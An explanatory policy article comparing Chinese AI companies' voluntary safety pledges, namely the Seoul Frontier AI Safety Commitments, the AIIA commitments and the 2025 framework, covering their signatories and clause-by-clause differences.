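# Chinese AI companies' voluntary safety commitments: the Seoul pledge, the domestic pledge and their results

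## What are these commitments, and who stands behind them?

Chinese AI companies' voluntary safety commitments are public promises to manage the serious risks of their models. Companies have made them through one international pledge and one domestic pledge. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the Beijing developer Zhipu AI joined fifteen companies from other countries in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). These cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, published its AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺, the AIIA commitments) with 17 initial signatories.

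### Promise, law, licence, treaty

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes in public, and breaking it mainly damages the company's reputation. A law, by contrast, applies to everyone within its scope, and a regulator or a court can punish a breach. Where a licence is required, a firm must obtain it before it may act. A treaty binds the states that ratify it and reaches companies only through those states' own rules. In the Seoul text, the signatories undertake to follow "voluntary commitments", with no penalty clause and no inspector. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI policy documents.

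Chinese developers are also subject to binding rules. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to evaluate their services, mainly to keep out politically sensitive content, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main online censorship office, must also review a generative AI product before a company may offer it to the public, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese institutions that do safety work. This review works much like a licence. The safety pledges are separate, and a firm can launch a model without signing either.

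By 2024, an earlier pledge had already shown how loosely a promise can bind companies. At the first AI summit, in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the British testers that access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited this report alongside the new Seoul pledge.

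### Why governments asked for promises

Governments turned to company promises in 2023. In July, many leading companies made the first round, the US Voluntary Commitments. Before hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, Britain asked developers to publish their safety policies. The UK government explained in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) that openness would show how companies were carrying out their promises, let developers learn from one another and raise public trust. The document also recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance, attach specific safeguards to each, and be ready to pause development or deployment if those safeguards were missing. The Seoul commitments rest on much the same idea.

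Part of the motive for these commitments was a shortage of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), mandated by the governments that met at Bletchley, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities faster than evidence about their risks arrives, so lawmakers risk entrenching measures that do not work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Companies can revise a voluntary commitment as the science changes, which eases the dilemma but leaves them in control of the revisions.

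Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who chairs that report, welcomed the Seoul pledge but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". He was quoted in a UK government press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), which gathers endorsements and so contains no outright critics. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to write some of the practices into law.

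### Two tracks at the summits

AI summits produce two kinds of document, which news reports often confuse. Governments sign the first kind, declarations. At Bletchley, the United States, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and twenty-five other countries signed one that acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At Seoul, ministers from 27 nations and the EU, but not China, agreed a statement of their aim to develop shared risk thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. These texts are political statements, not treaties, and their language is diplomatic. For example, in one passage of the Seoul Declaration, printed by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the governments "acknowledge"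 one initiative, "welcome" another and "look forward" to a third.

On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu, accepted the Seoul commitments. The British and South Korean governments secured and announced the pledge but did not sign it. The companies went further than the ministers at the summit. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model at all. More organisations joined later, according to a 7 February 2025 update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

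Zhipu's signature commits only Zhipu. It brings a Chinese company into an international safety arrangement, which is firm-level inclusion, but state-level inclusion would require bringing in the Chinese government or its official institutes. The Seoul text still gives governments a role, since companies are to set their thresholds with input from their "home governments as appropriate", which for Zhipu means the Chinese government.

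### The vocabulary of the pledges

A safety framework is a document in which a company says which risks it tests for, what level of risk it considers intolerable and what it will do if that level is reached. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an early example. An edition of *Common Elements*, a comparison of such policies, published after the Seoul summit, lists only two others, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept them.

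A risk threshold is the level of capability or risk beyond which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon until it has added protections. Specialists sometimes use the term more narrowly. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would class this example as a capability threshold and reserve "risk threshold" for limits that put a number on the likelihood or severity of harm. Under the Seoul text, a company may use either kind, provided that others can assess whether the model has crossed it.

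Red-teaming is testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. A tester might disguise a request for a dangerous chemical as a homework question and see whether the model answers. The Seoul signatories promise to do this with both their own staff and outsiders.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, such as DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Many people call such models "open source", although developers usually withhold the training data and code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot recall weights that others have copied, and that malicious users can remove the safeguards. It concludes that open-weight models need stricter warning levels and must be tested before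 release. This matters especially in China, where many of the leading developers publish their weights.

### Who runs the Chinese channel

The domestic pledge begins in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), a Chinese government department that houses a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT is in effect an arm of the state, though its work is research, testing and advice. Its experts publish articles that set out the ministry's view of current issues, and they contribute to policy and legislation. CAICT has also evaluated other organisations' AI systems since 2018. Its Fangsheng platform tests for gender bias, violent content, "public order and morality" and "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers. Elmgren and Guest read the last of these tests as a possible sign of concern about losing control of AI.

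AIIA is harder to classify. Formally it is an association of companies, universities and other organisations, with more than 500 members in 2021, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. In practice CAICT leads it and provides its secretariat. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also AIIA's secretary-general, as Wang (2025) reported for the Chinese technology site ITHome. A company that signs the AIIA commitments is therefore making a promise to an industry body whose office is inside a ministry's think tank, which ties the promise more closely to the state than a pledge to an ordinary trade association would be. But the promise is not made to the regulator. Elmgren and Guest expect that if anyone in China kept a model off the market on safety grounds, it would be CAC, which belongs to a different part of the bureaucracy.

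The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) also appeared in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies in the United Kingdom and elsewhere that study and test advanced AI for serious risks. CnAISDA is a coalition whose members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and its Chinese name uses the word for "network" rather than "association". When Singer and colleagues examined it in mid-2025, they found no separate staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad.

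Whether CnAISDA counts as a state body is less clear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who has spoken for it, wrote that it had government support. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed this, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025). That article shares its authors with the longer study by Singer and colleagues, so the two count as one assessment. Both leave the exact tie to the government ambiguous.

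On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CnAISDA's members launched the next version of the domestic pledge, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework (the 2025 framework). It adds international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks to the AIIA commitments. CAICT again took the lead, and the preamble describes the method as industry "self-discipline" (产业自律). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new China-led world AI organisation will displace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That organisation now exists, and it started with 29 founding signatories and a headquarters in Shanghai, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

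### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) covers both "safety", which usually suggests protection from accidents and unintended harm, and "security", which usually suggests protection from attackers and hostile states. The Chinese title of the 2025 framework uses 安全 once, and the official English title translates it as "Security and Safety". The name of the AIIA commitments could just as correctly be translated as "AI Security Commitments".

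The word 安全 can mean either safety or security, which affects what a promise covers. Elmgren and Guest cite the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who found that the Communist Party's phrase about keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" has historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology. BAAI's evaluation platform, FlagEval, has a category for "safety and values" that includes content "harmful to the national image" alongside help with cyberattacks and other crimes. A company can therefore truthfully report 安全 testing after testing only its political content filter, while another may use the same word for testing whether its model helps to make a weapon. Readers can tell which is meant only if the company describes the test.

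The Asia Society reported after the July 2026 World AI Conference that Chinese authorities still focus mainly on information security and content control. At the conference, however, Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" (失控) of AI, his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies doubted that this yet shows concern about AI systems with aims of their own. She noted that "controllable" (可控), another staple of Chinese AI policy, can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

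### Zhipu

Zhipu, listed as Zhipu.ai in the Seoul commitments and now called Z.ai, was the first Chinese company to sign them. It grew out of technology transfer from Tsinghua University and mainly makes the GLM family of language models. Its investors have included state-backed funds as well as Alibaba and Tencent, which were both among the first signatories of the AIIA commitments. The company claims several Chinese firsts, including the country's first model with ten billion parameters and its first open-source model with a trillion. At Seoul, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, spoke of "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety".

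### Timeline

- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies, Zhipu the only Chinese one among them, sign the Seoul commitments.
- December 2024: AIIA publishes the AIIA commitments with 17 first signatories.
- February 2025: MiniMax and 01.AI join the Seoul commitments around the Paris summit, where CnAISDA makes its debut.
- 26 July 2025: CnAISDA's members, led by CAICT, launch the 2025 framework in Shanghai.
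- July 2026: Xi Jinping speaks publicly about loss of control of AI at the World AI Conference.
- Second half of 2026: Zhipu and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, publish a risk management framework for frontier open-weight models.

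## Which Chinese firms signed which pledge, and how did they come to sign?

The three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were also among the 17 companies that launched the AIIA commitments. The other 14, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed only the domestic pledge. By January 2026 the domestic pledge had 22 signatories, but CAICT did not name the five new ones when it reported the total.

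### One Chinese name at Seoul

The sixteen companies that signed on 21 May 2024 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each had two companies on the list. The UK government stressed in its announcement that the group represented both the United States and China, although Zhipu was the only Chinese company.

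Three Chinese researchers endorsed the pledge in the announcement: Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Center for Long-term AI and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Zhang welcomed commitments by "a diverse group of Chinese, American and international firms", although Zhipu was the only Chinese firm in the group.

Singer (2025) reported in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the Seoul pledge's creators approached Chinese companies before the summit. The creators had concluded that an international arrangement would need companies from the world's second frontier AI power. Singer does not name the companies or report how they replied.

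Singer ranks Zhipu third by market share among Chinese companies that sell language models to businesses, though it was not one of China's giants. According to The Hindu, its backers included Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi. None of the four signed the Seoul commitments in its own name.

### Why the others stayed away

Singer argues that Chinese companies were not necessarily uninterested. The approach before the summit is weak evidence for this. It shows that the organisers wanted Chinese signatories and that some companies had a chance to join, but Singer's account is consistent with those companies having refused, run out of time or never answered.

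Any explanation beyond this is inference, but companies may have preferred to wait for a Chinese version. Singer says China has repeatedly launched a domestic project, phrased in the language of the Communist Party, before moving towards an international one. His example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. He argues that an idea lasts longer in Chinese policy if officials can trace it to Chinese roots. On this reading, the Seoul pledge came too early for most companies because no domestic equivalent existed yet.

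The signing dates only partly support this. MiniMax and 01.AI signed at home before joining the international list. But Zhipu signed in Seoul seven months before AIIA published anything comparable, so the lack of a domestic text did not stop every company. And of the sixteen companies that signed the AIIA commitments but had not signed in Seoul, only two had joined the Seoul list by early February 2025.

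Another possible reason is the content of the Seoul commitments, which centre on risk thresholds that the AIIA commitments lack. Singer suggests that the Chinese government, anxious to show support for AI after its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID-19 pandemic, could see such limits as too restrictive, and he offers this to explain why the domestic text differs. The same concern may have discouraged companies from signing in May 2024, but Singer does not claim this, and it would extend his speculation about the government to companies.

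### Two additions before Paris

The list of Seoul signatories grew on 7 February 2025, three days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. The UK government's page refers to the new signatories only as "additional organisations", but MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as MiniMax, 01.AI, the chip designer Nvidia and the Californian developer Magic AI.

MiniMax makes chatbots that play characters and multimodal language models, which handle images or sound as well as text. 01.AI specialises in open-source language models. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, is a Taiwanese investor and former executive at Google and Microsoft.

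Zhipu joined at a summit, and the official press release included a statement from its chief executive. MiniMax and 01.AI were added later in an update to a web page. The UK technology ministry did not respond to MLex's requests for comment, so it remains unclear who invited the two companies, when they agreed and whether the organisers approached the larger Chinese companies again. Signatories had promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, so a company that joined on 7 February had only three days to do so if the same deadline applied to it.

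The additions raised the Chinese share of the list from one company in sixteen to three in twenty, which MLex called a significant increase. Ten days earlier, Singer had hoped that more Chinese signatures would help build an international industry consensus, and he had singled out DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Tencent for the strength of their models. None of the four joined, though Alibaba and Tencent had both invested in two signatories, Zhipu and MiniMax.

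The UK page shows no later additions. The total also matches the one in CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a Chinese report on AI safety governance, which gives 20 Seoul signatories in September 2025. CAICT describes them only as developers of large models and does not mention that three are Chinese.

### The domestic list

CAICT drafted the AIIA commitments and published them through the alliance. It had worked through the alliance before. In 2019 and 2020, according to Singer, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations on AI governance and created an earlier pledge, the Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge (行业自律公约). Those recommendations later helped to shape China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company invited to sign in 2024 could therefore have seen the new pledge as an early sign of regulation, but no signatory's own account confirms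 that any did.

Sources differ slightly on the launch date. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) gives 24 December 2024. The English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in the AGORA database is dated 1 December, but that may stand for the whole month, which would make Concordia AI's date the more specific. Singer, writing in late January 2025, also places the signing in December.

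The first 17 signatories are more varied than the Seoul companies. Four are start-ups that build language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Six belong to large technology groups: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, the cloud arm of ByteDance. iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm are older AI companies. The remaining three are the security company 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Several of the 17 mainly apply AI or sell services around it, so not all of them are frontier developers.

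Concordia AI judged that most of China's leading AI developers supported the pledge, and called it the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety. Neither Concordia AI nor CAICT explains how the alliance arrived at these 17 companies. After the launch, CAICT asked the companies to send details of their safety work by 15 March 2025.

A search for "DeepSeek" or "MiniMax" in AGORA's English copy finds neither name, because Chinese companies sign under their registered names and the copy translates some of these literally. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Xiyu", the name of its Shanghai company.

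According to the registered names, ByteDance signed through Volcano Engine and China Telecom through its AI subsidiary, whereas China Mobile signed as a whole group. The pledge has no clause that extends a subsidiary's signature to its parent company, so it is uncertain whether Volcano Engine's promise covers models that other parts of ByteDance develop.

### From 17 to 22

CAICT's January 2026 report counts 22 signatories to the AIIA commitments, up from 17 on the original list. At least one of the five newcomers had probably joined by July 2025, because 18 companies published their safety practices under the pledge that month. CAICT gives no joining dates for the others.

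The figure of 22 is a count of signatures, and CAICT does not discuss whether any firm has withdrawn. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was missing from what it called the "second round" of commitments in 2025, but this does not show that DeepSeek withdrew from the original pledge.

The 2025 framework does not include another list of companies. CnAISDA's members launched it in July 2025, and Concordia AI's list of the founding members contains no commercial developer. CAICT said in its announcement, reprinted by the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025), that it would work with "signatory companies" (签署企业) to put the framework into practice, but it did not name any. The launch is therefore not evidence that 17 or more companies signed a new promise.

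### Who signed what

The table compares the first 17 signatories of the AIIA commitments with the Seoul list. It also includes Moonshot AI, the clearest absentee among leading Chinese developers. The AIIA column uses the list published in December 2024, and the Seoul column uses the UK list as last updated on 7 February 2025. The table omits the five companies that joined the domestic pledge later because CAICT's report does not name them.

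| Company | Name on the AIIA list, in AGORA's English version | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology | Yes | Yes, May 2024 |
| MiniMax | Shanghai Xiyu Technology | Yes | Yes, February 2025 |
| 01.AI | Beijing Zero One Everything Technology | Yes | Yes, February 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research | Yes | No |
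| Alibaba | Alibaba (China) | Yes | No |
| Ant Group | Ant Technology Group | Yes | No |
| Baidu | Beijing Baidu Network Technology | Yes | No |
| ByteDance | Beijing Volcano Engine Technology | Yes, through its cloud arm | No |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems | Yes | No |
| Huawei | Huawei Technologies | Yes | No |
| iFlytek | iFlytek | Yes | No |
| SenseTime | Shanghai SenseTime Intelligent Technology | Yes | No |
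| Megvii | Beijing Megvii Technology | Yes | No |
| Fourth Paradigm | Fourth Paradigm (Beijing) Technology | Yes | No |
| 360 | 360 Security Technology | Yes | No |
| China Mobile | China Mobile Communications Group | Yes | No |
| China Telecom | China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology | Yes, through its AI subsidiary | No |
| Moonshot AI | Not listed | Not among the first 17 | No |

The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledge are all start-ups, and all three also signed the domestic pledge. The large technology groups and the state-owned telecoms companies signed only the domestic one. Of the four language-model start-ups that signed the domestic pledge, only DeepSeek has not signed the Seoul pledge. Three companies are too few to show whether size, ownership or something else determined which firms signed in Seoul.

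Moonshot's absence matters because its models are strong. In January 2025 Singer noted that Moonshot and DeepSeek had released open-source reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1. Moonshot was still prominent in July 2026, when DigiChina included the release of its Kimi K3 model among the topics of an expert forum on the World AI Conference. Moonshot may be one of the five later AIIA signatories, so the table shows only that it was not among the first 17. Meituan and Xiaomi, the two Zhipu investors missing from the original domestic list, may also have signed later.

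The gap is much wider for the Seoul commitments, which Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, Moonshot and Tencent did not sign. Singer wrote that most companies producing powerful generative models had signed at least one of the two pledges, but for China most of that coverage came from the domestic pledge.

### After Paris

The next summit in the series was scheduled for 19 and 20 February 2026 in India, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. Whether any Chinese company joined a company pledge there is unconfirmed. Neither existing list can settle this, because the UK page shows no change after February 2025 and CAICT published its count of 22 a month before the summit.

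In a separate pledge of 4 December 2025, eight platform companies, including JD.com, Meituan, Douyin and Xiaohongshu, promised Beijing's consumer association to label AI-generated content and ban deepfake impersonation of celebrities. This pledge concerns consumer protection rather than frontier AI (MLex, *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps*, 2025).

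## What do the two pledges ask of a company, and where do they differ?

Companies that sign either pledge promise to test their models before release, make someone responsible for safety and tell the public what their models can and cannot do. Only the Seoul signatories promise to decide in advance how much risk is too much, and to hold back a model if they cannot bring its risk below that limit. The AIIA pledge goes into more detail on protecting data and computer systems. Its signatories also promise to take safety measures when they release open-weight models, which the Seoul text does not cover. The 2025 framework added promises on misuse and international cooperation, but it still does not commit companies to set a risk limit or to hold back a model that exceeds it.

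### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul text opens with each company promising to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the summit in France, to show how it has kept the commitments. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, but they must explain the change in public. In AGORA's copy, this allowance covers all eight numbered commitments, so a company may also revise its thresholds and its rules for stopping.

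The companies then affirm eight "current best practices". They will have staff and outsiders red-team their frontier models for severe and novel threats, and will work towards sharing information. They will protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders, and encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. They will help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publicly report each model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They will also research risks to society and use frontier AI to address the world's greatest challenges. These practices apply to every frontier model, whatever its level of risk.

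The numbered commitments come next. Companies promise to:

- I. assess a model's risks throughout its life, always before deployment and "as appropriate" before and during training, considering foreseeable misuse and how well the safeguards work;
- II. set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how they chose them, give specific examples and monitor how close a model comes;
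- III. describe how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds;
- IV. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below it;
- V. keep investing in their ability to do all of this, and take account of new standards and research;
- VI. assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources, and keep their internal governance under review;
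- VII. publish how they are carrying out commitments I to VI, and share details that they cannot publish with trusted actors such as their home governments, as appropriate;
- VIII. explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the safety framework and the company's adherence to it.

Commitments I to V concern risk management, VI concerns accountability, and VII and VIII concern transparency. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, a paper by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson published by Britain's AI Security Institute, divides an effective framework in much the same way, into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance.

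Commitments II and IV are the core of the pledge because together they tie a company's decisions to its test results. Specialists call this an if-then commitment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such a rule triggers a specific response when a model reaches a capability threshold the company defined beforehand. Without the threshold, a company that finds a danger has to decide what to do under the pressure of a launch date.

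Each company chooses its own risk thresholds. The UK government summarised commitment IV as a promise not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", which leaves out who decides what is sufficient. Two signatories with different thresholds could find the same risk in similar models and reach opposite decisions without either breaking its promise.

The text also does not list severe risks. The ministers' statement at Seoul named help with building biological and chemical weapons as a severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the companies did not sign that statement. A company could therefore publish a framework without a biological threshold, although that would be hard to defend as a framework for severe risks.

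Two other phrases limit what the pledge requires. Commitment VIII asks companies to explain how outsiders take part "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so a company whose best model is well behind the leaders could argue that it has no obligations until it catches up.

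CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance describes the Seoul pledge inaccurately. It says the signatories promised to complete designated tests before release (承诺在发布前完成指定测试), but the pledge designates no tests. Each company chooses its own evaluations and considers the results of outside ones "as appropriate". CAICT also credited the pledge to the British AI safety institute, although the British and South Korean governments announced it. By replacing the thresholds and the stopping rule with a duty to test, CAICT's description makes the Seoul commitments look more like the Chinese ones than they are.

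CAICT had described the pledge more accurately thirteen months earlier, in a December 2024 report on AI risk governance. It wrote that sixteen companies had promised to report openly on how they manage frontier risks, to set "risk thresholds" (风险阈值), and to pause development and deployment when the risk was too great.

### The AIIA commitments

The domestic pledge has six commitments, with no definitions and no deadline. It applies to AI models in general, not only frontier models, which suits signatories that include telecoms operators and a security company. In the preamble, the companies present the pledge as self-regulation that uses safety to support "high-quality development", a stock phrase of Chinese economic policy. They also accept the oversight of "all stakeholders". The English text is in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

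Under Commitment I, a company names a leader responsible for AI safety and sets up a specialist team to assess risks. It manages risk throughout development and deployment, and sets out how it will identify and respond to risks. It also defines "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes "appropriate safety measures" when it releases models as open source. The baselines are the nearest thing in the domestic pledge to a threshold, but a baseline could equally be a limit or a minimum standard of ordinary practice, such as a pass mark on a content filter. Companies do not have to publish their baselines, explain them or do anything in particular when a model fails to meet them.

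Under Commitment II, companies promise to have red-teaming specialists test each model before releasing or updating it. This is firmer in one respect than the Seoul counterpart because it expressly covers updates, which can change a model's behaviour as much as a new release does. But its aim is different, as companies give priority to testing large models' understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and their performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could run all of these tests without checking whether its model helps people make weapons.

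Commitments III and IV cover data and infrastructure in more detail than the Seoul pledge does. Companies pledge to watch for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupt examples in the training data. They also pledge to encrypt operational data, restrict access to it and prevent their models from revealing business secrets or users' private information. They are to run regular penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on their own systems, and prepare an emergency procedure with clear responsibilities. The infrastructure covered is the software and hardware that run AI systems, not power grids or water supplies, though Singer describes these as more comprehensive requirements for data and "critical infrastructures". Neither commitment mentions the theft of model weights, the main security concern in the Seoul text.

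Under commitment V, companies disclose their safety measures and clearly explain what a model can do, the fields it suits and its limitations. They warn the public of potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. Commitment VI is to advance frontier safety research. This includes assessing bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and in embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls robots. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) singled out this commitment as the part of the pledge that matched international priorities. Under it, companies promise to study loss of control and publish the findings, but they don't promise to act on them.

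Some accounts credit the AIIA signatories with further promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) quotes them as promising "alignment checks" and continuous testing throughout a model's life. AGORA's copy of the pledge does not include alignment checks. It promises testing before a release or an update, and only general risk management throughout the life cycle.

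### What changed in July 2025

The 2025 framework keeps the first five commitments almost word for word. The main change to them is in the English version, which mostly replaces "safety" with "security and safety". The substantive changes are a revised commitment VI and a new commitment VII.

In Commitment VI, companies still promise to do frontier research, but they now also promise to assess the risk that people will misuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". Zhang and colleagues read this as a "possible nod" to catastrophic misuse. Their caution is justified, because the framework does not specify which fields or scenarios it means. The wording could cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also financial fraud using deepfakes. The Chinese verb translated as "prevent", 防范 (fángfàn), is also weaker than the English one. It means to guard against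 something, so a company that took reasonable precautions could say it had kept its promise even if misuse followed.

The bilingual text of the revision that CAICT released also omits the line on bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, which was the only passage in either domestic text that came close to addressing loss of control. CAICT's announcement presented the framework as an addition to the AIIA commitments and did not mention the deletion. Officials were still interested in the subject. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, added preventing loss of control to the principles in its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to Zhang and colleagues.

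In Commitment VII, companies promise to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and to share their experience and best practices in identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The rest of the commitment covers public education, skills training and narrowing the "intelligence divide" between those who have access to AI and those who do not. In the Chinese version of the preamble, self-discipline is the key to gaining the trust of society (社会信任), while in the English version it is a foundation for the trust of "the international community".

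It is unclear which companies have accepted the new wording. Zhang and colleagues write that five companies outside the original 17 signed the updated text, but CAICT counts its five later signatories under the December 2024 commitments. CAICT also grouped the safety practices that companies disclosed in July 2025 under six commitments, not seven, so the companies may not have adopted the promise on misuse.

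### The clauses side by side

The 2025 column gives only what differs from the AIIA commitments.

| Point | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | AIIA commitments, December 2024 | 2025 framework, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general | No change |
| Thresholds | Each company sets, explains and monitors thresholds for intolerable risk | Each company defines "realistic" risk baselines and need not explain them | No change |
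| Stopping rule | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | None | None |
| Outside testing | Outsiders join in red-teaming; companies consider other outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Specialists red-team before release or update; no mention of outsiders | No change |
| Misuse | Part of every risk assessment | No clause | Companies assess misuse in frontier fields and guard against it in high-risk scenarios |
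| Publication | A safety framework, and reports on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | Safety measures, capabilities, fields of use, limitations and potential risks | No change |
| Deadline | Framework due by the Paris summit, February 2025 | None | None |
| Open-weight release | No specific clause; the general rules apply | "Appropriate" safety measures | No change |
| Data security | Protection for unreleased model weights; nothing on training or user data | Encryption, access controls and checks for poisoned data | No change |
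| Who receives the information | The public; trusted actors, including home governments, receive further detail | The public and "all stakeholders" | Adds sharing experience in international dialogues |

Some of what the domestic columns leave blank still happens in practice. The AIIA text has no deadline, and Concordia AI called the pledge's timelines "undefined", but CAICT separately asked for details of companies' safety work by March 2025. Outside testing also happens under Chinese law, through the licence-like review of public AI services. According to Concordia AI, the cyberspace regulators get access to the model to check its performance, and both the provincial and the national authority must approve it.

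### How closely the domestic text follows Seoul

Singer argues that the AIIA commitments were probably "directly inspired by Seoul", because many specific promises are similar and some of the wording is identical. A common view is that the Chinese text follows Seoul's list of good practices but leaves out its rules on thresholds and stopping. An item-by-item comparison of the two texts largely supports this view, with some corrections.

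Three of the Seoul pledge's eight good practices have close counterparts in the AIIA pledge. The Seoul pledge covers reporting a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and AIIA commitment V covers capabilities, fields of application and limitations. Both pledges include research on risks to society, and AIIA commitment VI lists bias and discrimination as examples. The Seoul signatories also promise to use AI to address "the world's greatest challenges", and the AIIA signatories to help with "the most pressing challenges faced by society". This last parallel is the strongest evidence of borrowing, because the promise has little to do with safety and a drafter working from scratch would have had no particular reason to include it.

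Another three Seoul commitments have partial counterparts in the AIIA text. Both pledges include red-teaming, but only the Seoul signatories promise to bring in outsiders and to look for severe threats. Singer writes that both pledges include red-teaming "to identify severe threats", which is true only of the Seoul pledge. The Seoul pledge includes information sharing, while the AIIA pledge includes publishing research findings. Both cover cybersecurity, but the Seoul commitment is to protect model weights and the AIIA commitment is to protect data and systems.

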